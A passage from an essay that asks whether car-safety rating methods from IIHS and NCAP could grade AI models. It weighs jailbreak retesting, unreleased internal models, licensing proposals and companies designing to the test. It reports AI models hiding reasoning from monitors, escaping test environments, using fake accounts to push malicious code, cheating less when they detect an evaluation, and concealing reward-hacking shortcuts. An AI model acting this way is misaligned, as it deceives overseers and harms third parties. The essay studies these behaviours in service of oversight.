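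IIHS's attention-reminder test measures how soon warnings come, so three runs on the new software would have shown whether they came any sooner than before. The Tesla case is therefore only weak evidence that ratings can't keep up with software. It more strongly suggests that a rater has to budget for repeat tests.

AI models change more often than cars. In September 2026, Anthropic updated its latest Fable and Mythos models, partly because of complaints that they refused too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An update like that changes the behavior that a safeguard rating measures. If a developer updates its model every week and a rater needs four weeks to test and publish, the published grade applies to a version about four updates old.

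Unlike a car test, a chatbot test needs no track or driver, so a rater can repeat it cheaply. The rater could run 1,000 prompts a week and repeat the full test when the result changes. If a chatbot normally fails 10 of the 1,000, a week with 30 failures is very unlikely to be due to chance. Legislation could also help. The Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal by Anthropic (2026), would require large developers to publish a new system card when they release a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. Safeguards could weaken in small steps that might never trigger that rule, which is a reason to keep the weekly sample.

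Downloadable models have the opposite problem, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer update the safeguards or cut off a user. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this argument, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Tesla could recall nearly all of its cars, but a developer can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The grade for the original file would stay accurate for longer, but anyone can alter their own copy, and the grade might not apply to the altered version.

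### One job or thousands

IIHS can test driver monitoring with a few cheap props because the system does one job, whereas people use a single AI model to write code, ask about an illness and plan a holiday. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a general-purpose model can be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its maker intended. The EU's AI Act similarly regulates some systems, such as software that screens job applicants, according to their use, and places separate duties on the makers of very capable general-purpose models.

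Suppose a rater tested each of AILuminate's 12 hazards in 20 languages and with 10 kinds of user, and wanted 1,000 conversations for each combination. That would take 2.4 million conversations per model. Software could run them, but they would cover only chat, not what the model does when a customer connects it to an email account or a company's servers.

Longer lists also have a drawback. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework to warn against fixed lists of requirements. Items that turn out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the effort, while the list might leave out some of the biggest risks.

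But car ratings don't cover everything either. IIHS tests on straight, dry roads in daylight, so a buyer can't tell from its grades how well a camera tracks the driver's eyes on a rainy night. The grades are still useful because the claim is narrow, and a grade for how a chatbot treats a user in crisis could be just as narrow. Amodei's proposal also requires tests in only four areas. The objection is strong against a single overall grade for "AI safety" but much weaker against a grade for one named danger.

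### Skilled attackers

IIHS can use a baseball cap and an ankle weight to imitate fairly well the drivers it worries about, who are mostly bored, with a few who want to watch a film. A driver who fools the system defeats it in one car and shares the danger, whereas someone who gets around a chatbot's refusals can post the method for strangers to copy and may be in no danger from what they do with it. Attackers also keep learning, so a model that resists every known trick in January can fail against a new one in March, even if its developer has changed nothing.

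Kierans and colleagues look to cybersecurity for a better precedent. In that field, a company's liability depends on whether it keeps watching for attacks, issues fixes, and works with outsiders who report flaws.

A rater could grade AI developers on the same things. For example, it could report 20 working jailbreaks to each developer, wait 30 days, and try each one again in its original wording and in five new wordings. The new wordings would test whether the developer had fixed the weakness or only blocked the original wording. Together with an estimate of what a successful attack costs, which FAR.AI already publishes, the results would measure how well a company defends its product over time. IIHS has no equivalent test, so the skeptics are largely right that raters should look elsewhere for a model on this point.

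### Models that customers never get

IIHS can rate a car because carmakers sell it to the public. The most capable AI models may never go on sale. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates, and some said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. Staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

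Anthropic already has a model like this. In August it described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Kierans and colleagues warn that regulators may not know internal models exist. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so any duty that begins at deployment would not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

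Product raters can't address this well, but auditors with access could do better. Under Anthropic's framework, an outside evaluator would be able to use the developer's most capable models, and the developer's six-monthly risk reports would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than its public ones. Until such a system exists, raters could at least state with each grade that it doesn't cover the company's other models.

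### Learning from small accidents

Car safety investigators have plenty of crashes to study. Before the Tesla recall, NHTSA spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was on, and concluded that the system gave drivers a false sense of security. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deadly crashes from federal filings, although redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

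Skeptics fear that the worst AI disaster would come without this kind of warning. Kierans and colleagues compare it to a reactor meltdown, where the damage could exceed what the industry could pay, and argue that discussion of liability must start when the risk is visible, not after the accident. Frazier conceded part of this point when proposing an AI version of IIHS. The same problem would make it hard for insurers to price tail risk.

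However, AI has begun to have small accidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and Anthropic and Meta separately reported models escaping their test environments. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A rater could turn any of these into a test, for instance by deliberately leaving a gap in an otherwise sealed environment and counting how often an agent goes through it.

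How much outsiders learn will depend on what companies have to report. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also includes theft of a model's weights and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but an incident like the Hugging Face breach might fit none of these. If the aim is to learn before a disaster, the rule should also cover accidents in which nobody is hurt.

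Some dangers may still give no warning. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help might never come to light.

### A power to stop a release

A poor grade from IIHS doesn't take a car off the market.

Amodei set out the best-known alternative on June 10, 2026. He accepts that AI is comparable to cars in its danger, writing that AI at its current stage resembles "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. But he wants to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

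Anthropic's framework, which came out with the essay, is more cautious. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It offers lawmakers a range of options. In one of them, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk, and would need to find one of these failures:

- the developer had not completed and published the required documents or outside evaluation;
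- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could fine the developer or ban further releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first.

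OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The evaluator in that proposal could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). ARI, a US advocacy group, goes further in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It wants the government to have the final say and to do the checking itself at first, because no private market for that work exists yet. It also argues that the United States accidentally had a form of licensing in June, when the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Investors and executives responded that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

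Some insiders went further, telling Mills that companies should stop training new models altogether. Amodei doesn't propose that, but he writes that the most powerful systems may come to look more like nuclear material than airplanes, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. A halt to training would deal with internal models most directly. A power to block releases does little about a model its maker never meant to release, and Anthropic's framework is not explicit about whether the agency could stop internal use.

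Critics of Amodei's plan suspect self-interest. In *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, Sellers quotes Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who said the plan had the "foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market". Sellers adds that the proposed rules closely resemble what Anthropic already does, though that doesn't make them wrong. The politics are also difficult, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

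The aviation model has many of the same weaknesses as the car model. Like a car, an airplane has one main job, and its crashes are obvious. As Kierans and colleagues describe, aviation standards require companies to document software so that auditors can trace it throughout its life, but nobody can yet trace a chatbot's answer that way. The differences between cars and AI are therefore a reason to give a regulator more power than IIHS has, but they don't give it better tests. It would still need benchmarks and a pass mark, and Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, told Axios that the labs might try to game those.

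### When a good grade reassures too much

Skeptics also worry that a published grade could make things worse by reassuring people who ought to be concerned. A recent car rating shows how this might happen. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* reported that the Model Y had passed all eight of the agency's driver-assistance tests, which covered features such as blind spot warning and automatic braking for pedestrians. The agency's head said the car "sets a high bar for the industry".

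None of the tests covered Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA's new ADAS tests* pointed out that NHTSA was investigating that system in about 3.2 million vehicles at the time. It also explained that Tesla came first because the industry had asked for and received a one-year delay, so most carmakers had not yet submitted a car. In September the Model Y also won IIHS's top award, which does not take the safeguard rating into account.

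Both results can be correct, and a buyer could still conclude from them that Tesla's automation keeps drivers attentive, which neither measured. It isn't clear that buyers did. With AI, legislators might draw the wrong conclusion. They could see that a company's chatbot is rated "Very Good" at refusing harmful requests and decide that the company needs no further oversight, while it runs a more dangerous model internally.

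The safeguard ratings partly answer this objection. Autopilot was already giving drivers a false sense of security before IIHS graded it, and a poor grade counteracts that. The problem is high grades with broad names. A rater can reduce it by naming the grade after the test ("resists jailbreaks" rather than "safe"), listing what it didn't examine, and refusing, as IIHS did in 2024, to award a top grade just because one product beat the others.

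### Grades alongside a license

Raters reply that car safety never required a choice between ratings and law. NHTSA oversees recalls and also runs its own rating program, and IIHS can test what the legal standards leave out. In October 2026, IIHS used its crash-prevention tests for cars to rate cargo vans and heavy pickups, many of which are exempt from government standards for passenger vehicles, including airbag requirements (IIHS, 2026). Marginal and poor ratings were common, but at least one vehicle did well in each test, which gives regulators evidence that manufacturers could meet a stricter rule.

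Anthropic's framework gives independent evaluators a similar role, since the agency could base its case for blocking a model on their findings. Under the framework, the agency could also grade evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they explain their reasoning, and randomly assign the best ones to developers to stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. This would partly answer Weil's objection to hired verifiers. ARI would accept private evaluators once the market matures, but insists that they can never replace the government's authority to act.

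A licensing agency couldn't use most of today's AI grades, though. It would need a separate result for each danger, with a pass mark, before the model's release. IIHS published its Tesla grades three months after the recall, and an AI rater on the same schedule would be too late to inform the licensing decision.

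## Do companies design to the test, and does it matter?

A regulator with the power to stop a release would still need tests, and companies can target any test that is published. A carmaker that wants a better braking grade can make its cars brake better in general, or it can design to the test by improving braking only in the situations the rater measures. Some companies have gone further and sold products that recognize a test and behave differently during it. In 2015, US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that cut their emissions during official tests.

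A buyer can't tell from a good grade which of these the company did. The safeguard ratings as a whole don't show this either, because there has been only one round. The best evidence on carmakers comes from the institute's crash and braking tests, which go back much further.

### Better brakes

From 2013 to 2022, IIHS tested automatic emergency braking by driving cars at 12 and 25 mph toward a dummy car in the middle of the lane. It dropped the test once every vehicle it tested was earning the top rating. The replacement test uses speeds of 31, 37 and 43 mph, and a car at 43 mph has about three times as much kinetic energy as it does at 25. IIHS also added a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, and in some runs it places the car or motorcycle off-center in the lane.

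In April 2024, only 3 of the first 10 small SUVs earned a good or acceptable rating in the new test. By February 2025, 22 of the next 30 vehicles had, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025).

Much of this is probably real improvement. Speed reduction makes up two-thirds of the maximum score, and the good-rated systems stopped before impact in every trial with the car target. A carmaker probably couldn't do that at three speeds, with the target in several positions, without also making the car stop better on the road.

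The two groups aren't directly comparable, though. The first ten were all small SUVs, while the next 30 included several expensive models, such as the BMW X6 and Cadillac Lyriq. Ten months is also a short time to develop a braking system, so some of the better systems were probably already in development before IIHS published anything. In October 2025, IIHS (2025) acknowledged that the real-world value of a good rating in this test had yet to be documented.

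Motorcycles were the most common problem for the systems that fell short. In the 43 mph test, all of the acceptable-rated systems hit the motorcycle target, some at more than 25 mph. All of the poor-rated vehicles hit it even in the 31 mph test. The old test didn't include a motorcycle, so a car could have earned the top rating in 2022 even if its maker had done little about motorcycles.

### The other side of the car

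The clearest case of designing to the test involves the small overlap crash test, which IIHS introduced in 2012. A car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only a quarter of its width, as if its front corner had struck a tree or another car. The barrier misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many carry no passenger.

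Most models did badly at first. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. To find out whether the passenger had benefited too, IIHS engineers crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported the results below. "Intrusion" is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

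| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side | What happened on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Same structural performance, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
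| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | Up to 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

When the engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the left and right. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, so an inspector would have had to crash them to find that they protected the passenger less well than the driver. Their makers had probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimeters of metal on the driver's side.

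Some of the differences may have causes other than designing to the test. IIHS thought the small ones in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car. The Encore's problem was its airbags. That leaves four of the seven vehicles with a large structural difference between the driver and passenger sides.

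IIHS also crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in its older moderate overlap test, which uses 40 percent of the car's width. Both performed about as well as they had on the driver's side and would have been rated good, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to ordinary engineering. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries that drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the other side of the car. No other organization ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to make both sides equally strong in that kind of crash. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4's poor passenger protection in the small overlap test fits this explanation.

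IIHS was partly responsible for carmakers starting with the side it tested. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said their choice was not surprising. "In fact, we encouraged them to do that in the short term," he said, if it meant they could improve more vehicles quickly. Fred Meier of Cars.com reported in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* that Toyota gave much the same explanation. The company called the test "severe, specialized" and said it had strengthened the driver's side at once instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both. It added that vehicles on its new platform, beginning with the 2016 Prius, had improvements on both sides.

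This defense is reasonable for the first year or two, because a fix that protects only drivers still protects someone in every crash. An IIHS study later found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The defense is less convincing for a 2015 model, three years after the test began. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and a family choosing a RAV4 for its good rating could not have known that the rating covered only the driver's seat.

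### When the passenger began to count

IIHS started publishing passenger-side ratings in October 2017, 16 months after the study. Of the first 13 midsize cars, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None was rated poor or marginal for structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*. In the two marginal cars, the Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat, the dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard.

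Many of the cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the IIHS test and for another test that the government was only considering. "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," Mueller said. Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017) reported that a car now needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win IIHS's 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award, which gave carmakers a reason to care about the test.

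Midsize cars may have been better than small SUVs to begin with, but small SUVs also did well when IIHS rated seven more of them in April 2018. Five were rated good, the Mitsubishi Outlander Sport marginal and the Ford Escape poor, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018). Ford's Fusion had earned a good rating six months earlier. A company may fix a problem in one model and leave it in another, so a rater can't assume that a good result for one model applies to the others.

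Designing to the test therefore did limited harm here, and IIHS could correct it. Drivers got real protection early, but passengers got it about five years later than they could have.

### Tests that carmakers hadn't prepared for

The software engineer Dan Luu used these changes in crash testing to compare 12 makes of car. In *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?*, Luu reasons that the first results from a new test show how a car performs when its maker could not have designed it for that test. Luu therefore counted only models introduced before a new test or at about the same time.

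Only Volvo did well throughout. Every Volvo model Luu examined was rated good when IIHS added its roof test in 2009 and its small overlap tests for the driver's side in 2012 and the passenger's side in 2017, though Volvo did change the timing of one model's side airbag. Volvo had been running its own small overlap crash tests before IIHS did. On the driver's side test, none of the six unmodified Toyota models was rated good (one was acceptable, four marginal and one poor), and five of seven Nissans were poor.

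BMW and Mercedes seem to have responded to the driver-side test by improving protection on both sides. Both BMWs with usable results were initially rated marginal on the driver's side, but all five BMWs that IIHS later tested on the passenger's side were rated good. Toyota mostly strengthened only the driver's side, and its passenger-side results tended to match its driver-side results from before the changes.

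These comparisons rest on very few crashes. Luu had between one and seven unmodified models for most makes, and IIHS usually crashes only one car of each model. It crashed a second Dodge Dart because the cameras inside the first one lost power. The driver's door stayed shut in the first crash and opened in the second. A few more crashes like that could easily change a ranking of manufacturers.

Volvo's record also didn't last. IIHS later made its side test harder, with 82 percent more crash energy. In the first results, from October 2021, only one of 20 small SUVs, the Mazda CX-5, was rated good, and Volvo's was rated acceptable. Other carmakers again improved within about a year, and ten of the next 18 midsize SUVs were rated good, according to Automotive Fleet. Luu's method is probably better evidence about the industry than about any one company. It shows that most carmakers had not prepared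 for a crash until somebody graded it.

Luu also points out that carmakers sell different versions of what looks like the same car. The version of Nissan's NP300 pickup made for Africa, where nobody had published crash tests until recently, did much worse in a crash test than the version made for Europe. An AI developer can do something similar by selling one model through several apps with different filters.

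### Test agencies' names in Tesla's code

Software can allow a product to detect that it is being tested. In September 2022, a hacker known as "green" found the names of several car-rating programs in Tesla's software, including Euro NCAP and its Australasian counterpart, ANCAP. The Tesla Model Y had just received the highest overall score of any car under Euro NCAP's newest rules. Green didn't know whether the names affected how the car drove, but pointed out that Tesla could already switch some features on or off by location.

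Euro NCAP opened an inquiry after a car website asked about the labels. Tesla told Euro NCAP that the labels only identified the region a car was set up for, since road signs and laws differ, and that every production car had the same code. The inquiry found no evidence of cheating or of cars using their location to recognize a test track. *Tesla Didn't Likely Use Codes, GPS To Cheat Crash Tests* (Loveday, 2022) quotes a statement by Euro NCAP's program director, Aled Williams, who said Tesla "absolutely" denied that its cars used location in this way.

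Tesla's explanation is plausible, and the timing fits, because the ANCAP label appeared as the Model Y went on sale in Australasia. But Euro NCAP had been unable to verify what the code did, according to CarExpert (2022), the website that had raised the question. Euro NCAP's conclusion therefore depended partly on Tesla's word. CarExpert offered ANCAP a better check, which was to test a Tesla the website had obtained itself, at a random location. There would be no need to read the code if that car performed like the one in the official test.

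Williams also explained that car tests are predictable because Euro NCAP defines them precisely, so that it can repeat them and compare cars fairly. As a result, it can't guarantee that a car that does well on the track will do well in every situation on the road. Euro NCAP was looking for ways to make its tests more robust.

### Tuning AI models to benchmarks

Computer companies were designing to benchmarks long before chatbots. According to Luu, Sun once changed its compiler, the program that turns code into processor instructions, in a way that made one part of a standard speed test run 12 times faster. That alone raised its processor's overall score by 20 percent, though few customers would have noticed any difference.

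Companies can also design to the test on AI leaderboards. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download.

A developer can also gain from a leaderboard without doing anything improper. On September 15, 2026, a model called "3.8 Flash" appeared on LMArena and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google later confirmed that it was Gemini 4 Argon, its next flagship, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026). Testing under another name lets a developer learn what voters think before the launch. But if a developer tests ten equally good versions, each score has a typical random error of 10 points, and it announces only the best score,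 that score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Gemini 4 Argon also shows how hard it is to prove that a company has tuned a model to the tests. Argon came first on 12 of the 18 benchmarks for which Google published results, and tied for first on another. Within a day, some people were saying that it struggled with real work, while Google stood by its performance (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). A Chinese article describes the model as an exam-taker in its title.

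Google's Argon scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on one software engineering test and lower on another. On DeepSWE, which measures long software projects, Argon scored 77.9 percent and Astra 74.1. On FrontierSWE, Argon scored 55.0 and Astra 65.5. Google could have produced this pattern by tuning Argon to DeepSWE, but it could also arise if the tests measure different skills and Argon is better at those DeepSWE measures. Google published the FrontierSWE result itself, which is slight evidence against tuning. Benchmark tuning is probably common, but complaints about a new model in its first week are weak evidence of it.

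### AI models that recognize a test

Unlike a car with conventional software, an AI model can work out from the situation that somebody may be testing it. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can arise without the developer intending it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research found it in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in June 2026. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases.

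A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show that the results were wrong. But when Anthropic's researchers used tools that read a model's internal state, they found awareness of a test connected to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A rater would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a grade.

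Two studies from November 2026 tried to measure the effect directly, and at first they seem to disagree. One, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 percent to 53.

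This would matter a great deal for a rating. Across a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, so a rater would have called Fable 5.2, the newer model, three times as honest. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, and peralice came to think that the two models misrepresent their work and exploit weak graders about equally often. The research took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so the exact numbers may not hold up.

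The other study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests put an agent in the middle of a long task and check how it responds to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so a safety grade based on those tests would have been too harsh. A product that cheated would have done better in the tests than in real use.

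In this study, telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the test was for did. The right explanation and a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly tended to have the largest gaps between testing and use.

This may also explain the Fable result. The added line described the benchmark to the model as a measure of behavior, so it revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. If that is right, the direction of the error depends on what a model infers the rater wants. A model might push past a warning it would normally respect if it mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, but it might be more careful than usual if it recognizes the safety test. A rater therefore couldn't correct the error by adjusting every score by the same amount.

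During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. The newer models would deserve a better grade if training explains the improvement, but if awareness explains it, they might behave as badly as Mythos 5 in a setting that didn't look like a test.

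Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. A rater who follows this advice should trust a failing grade more than a passing one. The small overlap test had the same asymmetry, since a poor driver-side rating showed that the driver was poorly protected, but a good one didn't show that the passenger was safe.

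A model might also do badly on purpose, for example by hiding a dangerous skill. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by December 2025 AISI had found that models could do this when told to, but had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and models have become better at recognizing tests since then.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

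Training can teach a model to satisfy a check without fixing the problem, even when nobody plans it. Google described an example in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on that model. In a small training run that wasn't part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without really doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 percent during the run, according to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to the total number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

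Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run, though a single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized product.

Grading what a model writes about its own reasoning is risky. If a rating took off points for every admitted shortcut, developers would have a reason to train models to stop admitting them, and the grade could improve while behavior got worse. The rater should grade the finished work, as IIHS grades whether the car stops, and use the written reasoning only to help investigate failures.

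### What raters can do about it

The most common remedy for designing to the test is to keep some questions secret. MLCommons already keeps half of its AILuminate prompts private. If the two halves are equally hard, the difference between a chatbot's scores on them is a rough measure of how far its developer has tuned it to the published half. For a chatbot that fails about 10 percent of the time, a difference of more than about 0.8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. MLCommons could publish the difference next to each chatbot's grade.

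But questions become harder to keep secret as they are reused. To test a closed model, a rater normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could in principle keep them. The rater should replace some of the questions in every round, while reusing enough of them to compare one round with the next. It should publish everything about the test except the questions. IIHS published its new braking test in full, so carmakers knew that motorcycles counted and could work on stopping for them.

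A rater could detect special versions by anonymously opening ordinary customer accounts, running the same prompts on those and on an account the developer knows about, and comparing the results. This costs very little and would expose a case like Meta's. It does nothing about evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize a test from its wording on any account.

Unannounced variants are harder to make fair, as Williams's explanation suggests, because if each car faced a different variant, some would get an easier one. A rater can avoid this by choosing one variant in secret before a round begins, using it on every product, and publishing it afterward. For example, IIHS could announce that the driver in its monitoring tests may look at any of ten places instead of always at the steering wheel. It would then secretly pick one for the whole round, so carmakers would have to prepare for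 all ten.

The remedy with the best record is to test a similar case that nobody has been grading. IIHS needed only seven extra small overlap crash tests to show that a good rating could reflect protection on only one side of the car, and carmakers began to respond before the passenger's side counted toward anything. IIHS also extended its pedestrian-braking tests, which were all in daylight when they began in 2019. It added a night test in 2022, after an IIHS study found that most systems worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

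In both cases, IIHS chose the neighboring test because people were dying in that kind of crash. An AI rater could similarly use incident reports and complaints to choose its next test. If it had tested how a chatbot answers typed messages from people in crisis, and families reported bad answers in voice conversations, it would test voice conversations next. Once the rater publishes the result, developers will prepare for that case too, so the rater has to keep looking for new cases.

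These remedies do little if a model behaves in nearly every test as if it is being tested. A rater can at least run the same tasks with and without a line that explains their purpose, then report both results to show how much the line changes the model's behavior. If a model cheats 34 percent of the time without the line and 7 percent with it, the grade should use the 34 percent figure. Even that could be too low, since the model may have behaved as if it was being tested in both cases.

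The better check is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI says it now tracks the gap between the two. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of models in use among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. An outside rater can't make the comparison alone, because it has no records of what customers' agents did. An auditor with access could, if both sides used the same definition of a failure. Customers' conversations are private, so the developer would probably have to run the comparison on its own computers while the auditor chose the sample and checked the results.

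## Does a better grade mean less harm?

Comparing tests with real use can show whether a score describes how a product behaves. A rater also needs to know whether products with better scores hurt fewer people. Checking this is called validating the rating. For cars, researchers count the deaths or crashes in cars with each grade, divide by how much people used those cars, and adjust for differences in who drove them and where.

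The kind of use matters as much as the amount. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that interstates carried 26 percent of the miles Americans drove in 2021 but had 10 percent of the crashes. The crash rate per mile was therefore about three times as high on other roads. A system that drivers switched on only on interstates would look about three times as safe as other driving even if it did nothing. Claims Journal reported Tesla's claim that its cars are about five times safer with Autopilot on than off. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving, the gap between the two crash rates shrank.

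### Side-crash grades and driver deaths

The side-crash rating has some of the best evidence. In the test, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 mph. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund compared 72 groups of vehicles on US roads from 2000 to 2009. Every vehicle had side airbags that protect the head and torso, so the airbags alone couldn't explain a difference between grades.

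Teoh and Lund divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes by the number involved in them. They did this using the published rating, and again using a version that left out the back-seat dummy, because its measurements reveal little about the driver's risk. The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

| Grade | Deaths per 100,000 crashes, published rating | Deaths per 100,000 crashes, driver-only rating | Driver's risk compared with poor, driver-only rating |
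|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 91 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 135 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 126 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 277 | 347 | – |

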